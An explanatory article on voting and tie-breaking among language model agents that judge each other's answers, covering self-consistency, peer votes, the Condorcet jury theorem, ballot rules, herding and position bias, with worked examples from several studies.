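# Consensus and tie-breaking among language model agents that vote on each other's answers

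## What it means for language models to vote on each other's answers

When language models vote on each other's answers, several models answer the same question, some or all of them judge the answers, and a fixed rule turns those judgments into a single output. The method exists because models of similar quality still disagree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites measurements in which leading models of comparable accuracy gave conflicting answers to 16 to 38% of multiple-choice questions.

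*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of voting on graduate-level science questions with four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. One question asked whether the distance to a quasar was 6, 7, 8 or 9 gigaparsecs. Each model wrote an answer, read the others' answers, and then either revised its own or voted for one of the four models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4 first calculated 6. After reading that one model had calculated about 6.1 and another about 8.95, it redid the calculation and changed its answer to 8, which was correct. Three of the four models settled on 8, and that became the group's answer.

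In this setting, an agent is a language model together with its prompt and any tools it has. A candidate answer is one agent's answer that the group may select. The vote in the quasar case is a peer vote because the agents that wrote the candidate answers also cast the votes.

### Three procedures that go by the name of voting

Papers on language models use "voting" to mean models voting on each other's answers, panels of outside judges voting, or simply counting how often the same answer turns up. The three need separate treatment because a result about one may not hold for the others.

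The first method was to count answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a single model solve each problem 40 times, with some randomness in the wording and the reasoning. A short program then extracted the final answer from each solution and chose the most common one. The researchers hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Those scores are now out of date, but the method, called self-consistency, is still used as a baseline. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it raised the average accuracy of small open models over four benchmarks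 from 48.6% to 53.2%. The same count works when the answers come from several different agents. In either case, each answer counts as a vote, and no agent reads another's answer in order to judge it.

A judge panel is a group of models that evaluates answers it did not write. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three models to score diagnostic outputs against a reference diagnosis, then took the mean of their scores. Each judge worked independently, without knowing which model had produced the output. Other panels return a verdict instead of a score. The panel in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accepts a piece of machine-written database code only when every judge accepts it. A panel can also have one member. In a variant in *Consensus Is All You Need* (2025), one model drawn at random does not answer and instead picks the winner from the others' answers.

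In a peer vote, each agent is both a candidate and a voter. *MALLM* (2025) describes a software framework for discussions among agents. Its voting prompt gives each agent a numbered list of the group's final solutions, including the agent's own, and asks it to reply with only the number of the best one. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024), Kaesberg, who built that framework, lets agents vote for any agent, including themselves. Kaesberg expects a selection step to help because choosing the right answer from a list may be easier than producing it, much as multiple-choice exam questions tend to be easier than open ones.

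That conjecture suggests what a peer vote could add to a count of the agents' answers. If agents judge answers no better than they write them, each will tend to vote for whatever agrees with its own solution, and the vote will mostly reproduce the count while using more computation. A peer vote is worth the extra computation on such questions when an agent that wrote a wrong answer can still recognise a right one.

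### Essays, code and other answers that never match

Counting answers to find the most common one works only when answers can match. Two correct solutions to an arithmetic problem end in the same number, but two good essays on one topic may not share a sentence. If four essays all differ, each has a count of one and there is no winner. Wang and colleagues stated that self-consistency applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set. Judges and peer voters avoid this problem by voting for a candidate, such as "solution 2", so two voters can pick the same candidate whatever its text looks like.

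Two programs that do the same job rarely match line by line, but an engineer can run both on the same inputs and group programs whose outputs agree. A wrong program will end up in the same group as correct ones if the inputs don't trigger its errors.

For free text, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, placed all the responses in one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent of them. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness in open-ended answers, this raised the score of Google's PaLM 2-L from 62.1 with a single response to 67.7. On database queries, the method scored 45.5% with gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with 45.6% for running the code and grouping the outputs. The method does not count votes, because one model reads its own responses and makes the only choice. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended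 Self-Consistency* (2026) stays closer to counting. It uses software to convert each response into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and looks for the region where the responses cluster. Counting can thus work for essays, but it requires a test of when two essays amount to the same answer, which a peer vote does not.

### Ballots, majorities and ties among four agents

A ballot is what a voter submits. It can be a single choice, a set of approvals, a ranking or a distribution of points. Single-choice ballots are enough to define the basic terms. Suppose four agents have written answers A, B, C and D, and each votes for one answer.

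An answer has a plurality if it receives more votes than any other, and a majority if it receives more than half of all votes, which among four voters means at least three. A count is a tie if it produces no single winner under the voting rule in use, so the same count can be a tie under one rule but not under another.

| Votes | Outcome under a plurality rule | Outcome under a majority rule |
|---|---|---|
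| 3-1 (A three, B one) | A wins | A wins |
| 2-1-1 (A two, B and C one each) | A wins | tie |
| 2-2 (A and B two each) | tie | tie |
| 1-1-1-1 | tie | tie |

When four agents split their votes 2-1-1, the leading answer has a plurality but not a majority, because it received only half the votes. A system that requires only a plurality can accept that answer, but one that requires a majority has to do something further, such as hold another round or apply a tie-breaking rule.

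Consensus means that a required share of the agents, either a majority, two thirds, or all of them, agree on one answer. With four agents, a majority and two thirds both require three votes, since two thirds of four is 2.67, which rounds up to three. A 3-1 vote therefore meets both of these requirements but is not unanimous.

Published papers do not follow these definitions. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found it sometimes unclear whether different papers mean the same thing by consensus and majority voting, and reserves "consensus" for cases in which nobody disagrees. Kaesberg's "majority consensus" requires only 50% of the agents, so two out of four is enough. Tian and colleagues describe their winner as the answer with the majority of votes, but their formula selects the answer with the most votes. Their statistics count a tie whenever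 no answer has a majority, so a 2-1-1 split is recorded as a tie even though the formula selects a winner.

Counting votes can also be confused with counting answers. Suppose three agents each work out that a quasar lies at 8 gigaparsecs and a fourth arrives at 9. Counting the answers gives 3-1 for 8. In a peer vote, however, each of the four texts is a separate candidate. Suppose the agent that wrote 9 votes for its own text, and one of the other agents finds that text convincing and votes for it too. If the remaining two agents vote for two different texts that both end in 8, the count is 2-1-1 and the group returns 9, even though three of the four agents wrote 8 and the votes divide evenly between the two numbers. When the question has final answers to compare, designers can avoid splitting votes for the same answer by merging the candidates that give it.

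### The Condorcet jury theorem

The standard argument that a group's vote should beat a single voter's comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. The classic form of his theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter picks one option, that all voters have the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's being wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches certainty as the group grows through odd sizes, which rule out ties.

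If each voter is independently right 70% of the time, the majority of three voters is right with probability 0.784. This is the sum of the probability that all three are right, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are, 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The probability of a correct majority rises to 0.837 with five voters and about 0.90 with nine.

Going from one voter to three also shows why accuracy has to exceed one half for voting to help. The two added voters change the outcome only if both disagree with the first. They correct an error with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147 and overturn a right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. The difference, 0.084, is the gain from 0.70 to 0.784. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters lowers accuracy. Three of them produce a correct majority with probability 0.352, and nine with probability 0.27.

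If a coin toss settles ties, adding a fourth voter to three does not improve accuracy. Four voters who are each right with probability 0.7 choose the right answer with probability 0.784, the same as three, and they split 2-2 on about 26% of questions. The fourth vote does change how strongly the count indicates that the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that the majority in an 8-6 split among fourteen independent voters of this accuracy is right with probability 0.845. This probability depends only on the two-vote margin, so it is the same for a 3-1 split among four. Four voters who all agree would be right with probability 0.967.

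Sasahara and colleagues also caution against reading too much into dissent, because large groups of accurate voters often disagree. If twenty independent voters are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be correct, yet at least two voters are outvoted about 61% of the time.

Most peer votes offer more than two candidates. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the jury theorem to such votes in 2001, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). They proved that if each voter, independently, is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the probability that the plurality winner is correct approaches one as the number of voters grows. Voters can meet this condition even if they are right well under half the time. If errors spread evenly over the wrong options, *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) puts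 the threshold at one divided by the number of options, which is 25% for four. A large group of independent voters who are each right 40% of the time would probably choose the wrong answer from two options, but would probably choose the right one from four if the remaining 60% spread evenly over the three wrong answers.

All of these results assume that some option is correct, or at least better than the rest, before anyone votes. A physics question meets that condition, but an essay prompt may not. If there is no fact about which essay is best, the theorem gives no reason to trust the winner.

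Peer voting also makes it harder to assume that voters are disinterested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury models implicitly assume that everyone wants the group to decide correctly. But in a peer vote, each agent's own answer is among the options. An agent may vote for it because of self-preference bias, a tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality warrants. Even an unbiased agent that has just reasoned its way to 8 gigaparsecs has reason to think that the text defending 8 is the best one. If all four agents vote for their own answers for such reasons, the count is 1-1-1-1 and the ballots add no information to the answers.

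The other assumption is that voters err independently. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors can erode the majority's advantage or reverse it. Secret ballots do not help much, because they stop voters from influencing one another but do not remove the influences they share. Language models learn from overlapping data, and in a peer vote they also read the same candidate answers before voting, so one persuasive mistake can mislead several of them at once. The loss can be large even among judges with no candidate of their own. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters would. The 0.90 computed above is for nine independent voters.

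## How a peer vote runs, from first answers to final output

The group that settled on 8 gigaparsecs for the quasar followed a protocol in which, at each step, an agent either submits a new answer or votes for an existing one. Tian and colleagues tested this protocol on three benchmarks and then varied what the voters could see.

### Answering, voting and starting over

A vote names one agent's answer and gives a reason for choosing it. A new answer must differ from those already in the set, and it cancels every vote so far, so that all the agents reconsider with the new answer included. Voting ends once each agent has written at least one answer and voted on the current set. The answer with the most votes wins. If two answers tie, the one whose agent comes first in the system's configuration wins. The winning agent then reads the latest answers, along with the votes and reasons, and writes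 the final output.

Suppose four agents, configured in the order A, B, C, D, have each written an answer. A and C vote for B's answer. Before the other two vote, D finds a mistake in its own work and submits a corrected answer. This cancels the two votes already cast, and all four agents read the new set of answers. This time A and B vote for B's answer, while C and D vote for D's. B's answer wins the 2-2 tie because B comes before D in the configuration. If the designer had listed D before B, D's answer would have won with the same votes. Other tie-breaking rules, such as a coin toss, don't depend on the order of a list.

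The restart rule is meant to keep the group from settling on an answer too early. In the quasar case, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer only after reading the others' calculations, so a single round of voting on first answers would have happened before that correction. However, each new answer makes everyone read and vote again. The rule also lets a losing agent wipe out the count, although by default agents cannot see the votes and so cannot tell that they are losing.

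Agents in this protocol do not wait for one another, so a slow agent may read a faster agent's answer before finishing its own. Its first answer then lacks the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. The winner writes the final output after the voting ends, so no one votes on that output. This matters little when the output is a letter on a multiple-choice test, but the winner of a vote on essays could produce a text that the voters would not have chosen.

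### Accuracy against the best single model

The three benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions; IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions; and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. Voters saw the answers under labels such as "agent1" and could not see each other's votes. The table gives the percentage correct. The p-values come from an exact McNemar test comparing the group with each model.

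| | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of four | 87.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.9 (p = 0.629) | 66.0 (p < 0.001) | 69.6 (p = 0.634) |
| Grok 4 | 85.4 (p = 0.481) | 84.7 (p = 0.044) | 67.6 (p = 0.518) |
| GPT-5 | 84.8 (p = 0.359) | 87.4 (p = 0.795) | 69.2 (p = 0.934) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.2 (p < 0.001) | 63.6 (p < 0.001) | 62.8 (p = 0.003) |

McNemar's test compares the group with the single model using only the questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. On GPQA-Diamond, the group answered 173 questions correctly and Gemini answered 170. A p-value of 0.629 corresponds to ten questions that only the group got right and seven that only Gemini got right. Two equally accurate systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 63% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the group is better than Gemini on such questions. The group did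 not differ significantly from the best single model on any benchmark.

The group does better when compared with picking one of the four models at random, as someone might who didn't know which model suited which task. A random pick would score on average 81.1% on GPQA-Diamond, 75.4% on IFEval and 67.3% on MuSR, and the group beat those averages by about 6, 13 and 1 points. In this study, the group's benefit was protection against choosing the wrong model. Gemini, for example, had the highest score of the single models on GPQA-Diamond and MuSR but was 21 points behind GPT-5 on IFEval.

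It is unclear how much of that protection came from the voting. Tian and colleagues compared the group only with single models, not with a simple count of the four models' first answers, which might have done as well. The group also used more computation than one model answering once, which can matter a good deal. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents outperform multi-agent systems on questions that require several linked steps when both have the same budget of thinking tokens, the units of text in which a model reasons.

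### Right answers that lost the vote

At least one agent had the correct answer on 189 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions (95.5%). The group got 25 questions wrong, including the nine that no agent answered correctly. On the other sixteen, at least one agent was right but the group chose a different answer, and on five of those, at least two agents were right. Similarly, on the other benchmarks, at least one agent was right in 62% of the group's errors on IFEval and 64% on MuSR, and in more than half of those cases at least two were.

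Better coordination could probably close some of the gap between 87.4% and 95.5%. Tian and colleagues treat the gap as room for such improvement, but 95.5% is a generous upper limit. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so if four agents each choose a different one, one of them must be right even if all four are guessing. To pick the right answer, a voter would need to know more than any of those agents did.

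The paper's example of a failed vote is a question about ESPRESSO, an instrument on the 8-metre telescopes at the Paranal Observatory in Chile. The question asks how many of six listed stars the instrument could detect in a one-hour exposure. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correct answer, two, because its analysis included the fact that Canopus, one of the brightest stars in the sky, would saturate the detector. According to the paper, the other three agents did not account for saturation and answered three, and the group selected Gemini's answer. The paper concludes that a detailed but wrong analysis outweighed a correct one.

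The quoted vote does not fit this account. The voter praised "Agent 2" for recognising that Polaris is not visible, that two other stars are too faint and, "most importantly", that Canopus would saturate the detector. Excluding those four stars leaves two, the correct answer. Either the winning text's reasoning contradicted its own conclusion, or the voter was praising a text that did not win. Either way, the example is weak evidence that voters fall for persuasive analysis. Counting the answers would have produced the same error, because three of the four agents had answered three.

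### Showing who wrote each answer

In a second experiment, on GPQA-Diamond only, the researchers changed one setting at a time. When voters saw model names instead of neutral labels, three of the four agents voted for themselves more often. GPT-5's share of votes for itself rose the most, from 81.0% to 88.4%. Even 81.0% is high, but it does not by itself establish bias.

GPT-5 also won more often, on 40.9% of questions compared with 29.8% under neutral labels, while Claude and Grok won less often. Its wins rose by 11.1 percentage points and its self-votes by only 7.4, so probably either the other agents' votes shifted too or the configured order decided more of the outcomes. If other agents deferred to GPT-5's name, that would be a particular problem on this benchmark, where GPT-5 scored slightly below both Gemini and Grok.

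Ties rose from 28 questions (14.1%) to 46 (23.2%). At least one agent voted for itself in all 46 ties, and two or more did so in 43, compared with 22 under neutral labels. Self-votes make agreement harder because once two of the four agents have voted for themselves, a majority requires both of the others to vote for the same one of those two answers.

These figures include 2-1-1 splits, which the paper records as ties even though they have a winner under its selection rule. Only 2-2 and 1-1-1-1 splits go to the agent configured first. The paper does not count these separately from 2-1-1 splits, so 23.2% is an upper limit on how often the configured order decided the outcome. The paper reports 87.4% accuracy under neutral labels but gives no accuracy for votes with model names showing, so it is unclear whether the extra ties and self-votes led to more wrong answers.

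### Running tallies and herding

The other change was to let agents see the votes already cast. The first answer to receive a vote then won on 67.8% of questions, up from 54.1% when votes were hidden. Part of the 54.1% is unrelated to influence, since the first vote is already one of the four and a good answer tends to attract both early and late votes. The 13.7-point increase suggests herding, in which voters follow earlier voters instead of their own judgment. By agent, GPT-5's rate doubled from 40% to 80%, and the others rose 9 to 17 points. Some agents wrote that they were choosing an answer because it had "the majority of votes".

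Herding can make a peer vote less accurate. Suppose each of four voters would be right 70% of the time alone, but the last three always copy the first. The group is then right only 70% of the time, instead of the 78.4% that four independent voters would reach. The vote count also becomes misleading, because every result is 4-0 and 30% of them are wrong. With independent voters, only about 3% of unanimous results would be wrong.

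Real voters fall somewhere between these extremes, and following others can be sensible when those others know more. Tian and colleagues report that visible votes sped up agreement and could make it premature, but they give no accuracy for this condition either. Agents who saw the tally could also read the reasons earlier voters had given, so some may have changed their votes because a reason convinced them rather than because they were herding.

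*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that avoids this ambiguity because agents saw only counts. The agents took turns choosing from 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one population of 1,440 agents that never saw counts and sixteen separate populations of 720 agents each that saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In eight of these sixteen, the list also placed the most recommended songs first.

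When counts were visible, every model's recommendations moved away from those it made independently. The populations also diverged from one another, so a song could succeed in one and fail in another because of a few early choices. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did for 12 of the 13 models, and for all 13 when popular songs came first. In the original experiment, which used human participants and real music, early choices were the better predictor only when songs were listed by popularity. On average, the models differed from independent judgment about nine times as much as people did when the order was random, and four times as much when it followed popularity. Hashemi and colleagues call the human results a qualitative benchmark, because people heard and downloaded songs while the models read lyrics.

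Four agents answering a physics question have far fewer turns in which an early lead can grow than 720 agents recommending songs. The physics question also has a right answer, and the agents have worked on it themselves before they vote. The differences between models probably carry over to this setting better than the size of the effect does. Models without a reasoning mode strayed 2.4 to 3.2 times as far as reasoning models, and susceptibility fell as scores on a general capability index rose. GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first. Newer models may therefore herd less than the four that Tian's group tested in 2025.

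Designers may be able to check whether an agent is swayed by the tally before they assemble a group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how readily a single agent shares a post after seeing how many of the accounts it follows have shared it. Combined with a standard mathematical model of how behaviour spreads through a network, those measurements predicted whether posts would spread in full simulations with many agents. Measurements that ignored the number of earlier sharers did not. The equivalent test for a peer vote would show one agent the same candidate answers with different invented tallies and record how often its choice changes. Hiding the tally until everyone has voted is simpler, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it makes the answers worse.

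### The same protocol in working software

MassGen (2026), an open-source program that runs groups of agents on users' own tasks, works the same way. According to its documentation, agents read one another's most recent answers and then either submit a new answer or vote. Once all have voted, the agent with the most votes presents the final answer. The documentation's front page doesn't cover what happens in a tie.

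Several of the protocol changes in the release history up to June 2026 deal with timing. One, which the developers call a fairness gate, keeps fast agents from dominating the process. Another makes agents wait to vote until all of them have answered, so that a quick answer can't collect votes before the other answers exist. This is the default when an agent launches a group of helpers to work on the same task.

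Other changes limit restarts. MassGen checks whether a new answer is sufficiently different from existing ones, and a later addition blocks further rounds that would bring little improvement. Agents can also interrupt with a better answer without forcing a complete restart. Users can set how strictly agents judge quality when they vote, with three levels from lenient to strict and a separate setting for each agent. The winner can now evaluate its own answer before submitting it and send the group back to work. This gives the final output, which the agents don't vote on, at least one check, though by the agent that wrote it.

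The developers have also added a checklist so that agents can judge answers against listed criteria. An update to the checklist corrects for the order in which answers appear and breaks ties in a fixed way, but it may not apply to votes. All of these descriptions cover what the changes should do, not whether the group's answers improved.

The documentation advises against naming agents "agent1", "agent2" and so on, because this may expose their identities during an anonymous vote. Presumably the program uses similar names as its anonymous labels, so an agent whose real name is "agent1" could recognise itself. Tian's group used labels of this form, and they hide which model wrote an answer only if nothing else in the prompt links the label to the model.

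In an early demonstration by MassGen's developers, agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku were each asked which AI had won the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o's answer won 3-0 after a change of vote. The Gemini agent had correctly reported that systems from Google and OpenAI both reached gold-medal scores, but it judged GPT-4o's answer "more comprehensive" because that answer added details such as the number of problems solved. The developers present this as evidence that agents do more than defend their own answers, and it does support that claim. But when the candidate answers agree on the main fact, the vote is about presentation, so a unanimous result adds little evidence that the fact is correct.

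### A chairman instead of a count

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a small program called LLM Council. According to his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, the program sends a question to several models, asks them to "review and rank each other's work", and then has a chairman model write the final response. VentureBeat reported that the default council consisted of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, with Gemini 3 as chairman.

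The models first answer separately, so unlike the agents in Tian's protocol, they cannot copy one another. Each model then receives all the answers, labeled Response A, Response B and so on, comments on their strengths and weaknesses, and ranks them from best to worst. The set includes the model's own answer, as the software company VirtusLab points out in its description of the program. A model can therefore rank itself first, although the labels do not show which answer is its own. Finally, the chairman reads the question, the answers and the full text of the rankings, and writes a response.

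The peer rankings are only advice to the chairman, which could follow the answer that every model ranked last. The program calculates each answer's average position (1.0 if all four models rank it first) but does not pass these averages to the chairman. The chairman's instructions are to consider the answers and the rankings, including any patterns of agreement, and combine them into one response. Because the process does not select a winning answer, there is no tie to break.

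The answers also stop being anonymous before that decision. The chairman sees each answer next to the name of the model that wrote it, and in the default setup one of those answers comes from the chairman's own model. The rankings still use labels such as Response A and Response C, and the program doesn't identify which answer each label refers to, so the chairman has to infer this from the comments or the order of the answers. A later version of the design, from the agent framework Swarms, gives the chairman this information and shuffles the answers before the models rank them, so that the same model doesn't always appear first.

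Karpathy used the program to read book chapters and observed that the models were "surprisingly willing" to rank another model's response above their own. This seems to conflict with GPT-5's self-vote rate of 81%, but the two observations are hard to compare because Karpathy reported an impression without counts, and reading a book chapter doesn't commit a model to one option as an exam question does. The models consistently praised GPT-5.1 and placed Claude last, but Karpathy found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. VentureBeat takes this as a sign that models may share a bias toward length or a confident style. One user's preference can't establish that, but it does show that the voters' agreement may not match what the user wants.

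### Ranking the models themselves

The similarly named *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had 20 models judge one another to produce a leaderboard of the models rather than an answer to a user's question. The researchers chose emotional intelligence as the subject because people often disagree about the best response. Each model wrote five of the 100 test dilemmas, such as one about friends who make little effort to stay in touch after a move. All 20 then answered every dilemma, which gave 2,000 responses.

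The judges compared each response with that of one fixed reference model, Qwen-1.5-32B, and stated which was better and whether the difference was large. They made each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and conflicting results counted as a tie. A statistical model then converted wins and losses into a score for each of the 20 models. Qwen-1.5-110B came first, ahead of GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it had an advantage because the reference was a smaller model from the same family.

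Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the whole council did. Excluding models' judgments of themselves changed the rankings only slightly, because each model's own judgments make up just a twentieth of its assessment and the results of 100 dilemmas partly average out. But when four agents vote on one question, each agent's own ballot is a quarter of the total. If A and B vote for A's answer while C and D each vote for their own, A wins 2-1-1. Without the three self-votes, B's vote alone decides the result.

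In a study in which 102 people compared responses by nine of the models, the council's combined ranking also matched human preferences better than any single judge's ranking did. But a model's own score on the dilemmas had almost no correlation with how consistently it judged when the order of the responses changed, or with how clearly its judgments separated the other models. If the same holds for questions with a right answer, the agent most likely to solve a problem is not necessarily the best judge of other agents' answers.

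## What voters write on the ballot and how ballots are counted

An agent that has read four candidate answers may rate two of them as equally good, or one as certainly wrong. The single-choice ballot in Tian's protocol records only the agent's top choice, although the agent can mention its other judgments in the reason it gives. Other ballots collect more of this information, and different rules for counting them can elect different winners from the same opinions.

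### Four kinds of ballot

On a single-choice ballot, the voter names one answer. On an approval ballot, it marks every answer it finds acceptable. On a cumulative ballot, it divides a fixed number of points among the answers, for example by giving seven points to one answer and three to another, which also shows how strong its preference is. On a ranked ballot, it lists the answers from best to worst.

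Approval ballots can prevent vote-splitting. In the earlier quasar example, the text ending in 9 won 2-1-1 because the two voters who favoured 8 chose different texts. If those two had approved every text ending in 8, each of these texts would have tied with the text ending in 9 at two approvals, accurately reflecting the voters' even split between 8 and 9.

Each of the more detailed ballots has a weakness. In approval voting, an agent that approves every answer has no more influence on the result than one that abstains. Approval voting also did badly in a comparison of seven decision protocols, described in a later section. Cumulative points are hard to compare between voters because one agent's seven points may express the same confidence as another's five. Rankings avoid that problem, but a strict ranking makes a voter put one answer above another even when it considers them equal.

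### Five voters and three answers

Suppose five agents rank answers A, B and C. Two rank A first, then B, then C. Two rank C first, then B, then A. The fifth ranks B first, then A, then C.

A plurality count uses only the first choices. A and C have two each and B has one, so A and C tie.

Instant runoff also starts with first choices. If no answer has a majority, the rule eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its ballots to the next choice on each. Here B drops out, and the one ballot that ranked it first goes to A, which wins 3-2. Eliminations need a separate tie-breaking rule because two answers can share last place, as when four voters split 2-1-1. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark that tests how models vote under different rules, breaks such ties with a fixed priority order.

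The Borda count gives an answer one point for every answer ranked below it on a ballot. With three answers, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place none. A receives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points, and C receives 2 + 2 = 4. B wins with 6 points, one from each of four ballots and two from the fifth.

Copeland's method compares the answers two at a time and elects the one that wins the most comparisons. Three of the five voters rank B above A, and three rank B above C, so B wins both of its comparisons. A beats C 3-2 and comes second. B is also a Condorcet winner, meaning an answer that beats every other answer head to head.

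| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 2 | 1 | 2 | A and C tie |
| Instant runoff (final round) | 3 | out | 2 | A wins |
| Borda (points) | 5 | 6 | 4 | B wins |
| Copeland (pairwise wins) | 1 | 2 | 0 | B wins |

B is the favourite of only one voter, but nobody ranks it last. If the candidates are essays, electing B is sensible because everyone places it first or second. But if they are three different solutions to a physics problem, at most one is right, and a second place may only mean that the voter found the text well presented. Plurality suits voters who can recognise the right answer but have little idea how to order the wrong ones.

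Instant runoff uses some of the lower rankings and ignores others. The two agents that ranked C first also preferred B to A, but the count never uses that preference because C has not been eliminated when A wins.

Borda uses every position and treats each step down the ranking as the same loss of quality. A different scale can change the winner. If a first place is worth 1, a second place 1/2 and a third place 1/3, A leads with 3.17 points to 3.00 each for B and C. Borda can also reject a majority's first choice. If three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then B beats A by 7 points to 6. Copeland's method would elect A. It counts only who wins each comparison, so a 3-2 result is worth as much as 5-0.

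### Kemeny's method

The Kemeny method, also called Kemeny-Young, selects the complete ranking of answers that has the fewest conflicts with the ballots, and the top answer in that ranking wins. Each time a ballot puts a pair of answers in the opposite order from the ranking, that counts as one conflict.

Suppose three voters submit the rankings A-B-C, B-A-C and C-A-B. The ranking A-B-C conflicts with the second ballot on one pair and with the third on two, and its total of three conflicts is the lowest of any ranking. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three ballots as an example but gives the result as B-A-C, which has four conflicts. With four answers there are only 24 rankings to check, but the number grows quickly as answers are added.

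The method has a statistical justification similar to Condorcet's jury theorem. If the answers have a true order of quality, and each voter independently orders any given pair correctly with the same probability, above one half, then the Kemeny ranking is the one most likely to be the true order. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that this holds only under certain models of voters' errors. It fails, for instance, if the voters share a mistake.

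### When the majority goes in a circle

Pairwise comparisons don't always produce a winner. If three voters rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2-1. This is called a majority cycle, and it can happen even when every voter's own ranking is consistent. All four rules in the table above would leave a three-way tie on these ballots.

Less symmetrical cycles can have different winners under different rules. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) explain instant runoff with eight rankings that happen to contain a cycle. Three are A-B-C, two are B-C-A and three are C-A-B. A beats B 6-2, B beats C 5-3, and C beats A 5-3. Instant runoff elects C, while Borda elects A with 9 points to 8 for C and 7 for B. Copeland's method has a three-way tie, and Kemeny's method has a tie between the rankings A-B-C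 and C-A-B.

If three voters ranked three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, would form a cycle. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) points out that cycles are common when the candidates are nearly equal. In that case a group loses little by picking any answer in the cycle.

A single judge can also contradict itself when it compares answers two at a time, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A ranked ballot can't contain a cycle like this. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models produce such cycles. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters decided who should have priority in pairs of people seeking housing assistance and pairs of emergency-room patients. Across four datasets of 325 to 698 cases, the researchers collected comparisons for 40% of the pairs and looked for triples with all three comparisons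 available.

The coefficient of consistency equals 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, which means that roughly 2 to 5% of triples were cycles. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are circular.

These small models therefore produced far fewer cycles than chance would. Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cycles stayed about the same in larger random subsets of cases. They take this as evidence that the models' errors are not concentrated among close cases, although a standard statistical model predicts that they would be. However, a random subset has the same expected share of cycles as the full set whatever causes them, so this test can't show whether the errors are concentrated among close cases.

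A judge can produce few cycles and still judge badly. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer would produce none. A judge that is consistent within one run may also rank the answers differently in the next. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's final rankings changed least between runs.

### Position bias and asking in both orders

Some contradictions arise from position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Designers usually check for this by asking the judge about each pair twice, swapping the two answers the second time. If the judge picks the same answer both times, its preference doesn't depend on the order. If it picks whichever came first both times, it has voted once for each answer, and the designer can treat the pair as a tie.

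*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) gives a reason to count a verdict as a tie if it changes when the two answers swap places. Its four judges agreed with the reference verdict on 60 to 69% of pairs when their choice stayed the same after the swap, but on only 47 to 51% when it changed. The changed verdicts were about as reliable as a coin toss, so turning them into ties loses little.

Counting only the verdicts may still lose information. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared research designs with versions that contained a planted flaw, and often chose correctly when the two were presented in one order but not the other. In most of these cases (92% for Claude Opus 4.6), the explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw. The correct verdict was therefore more than luck, and the model had missed or discounted the flaw in the other order. The verdicts alone don't show which of the two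 to keep.

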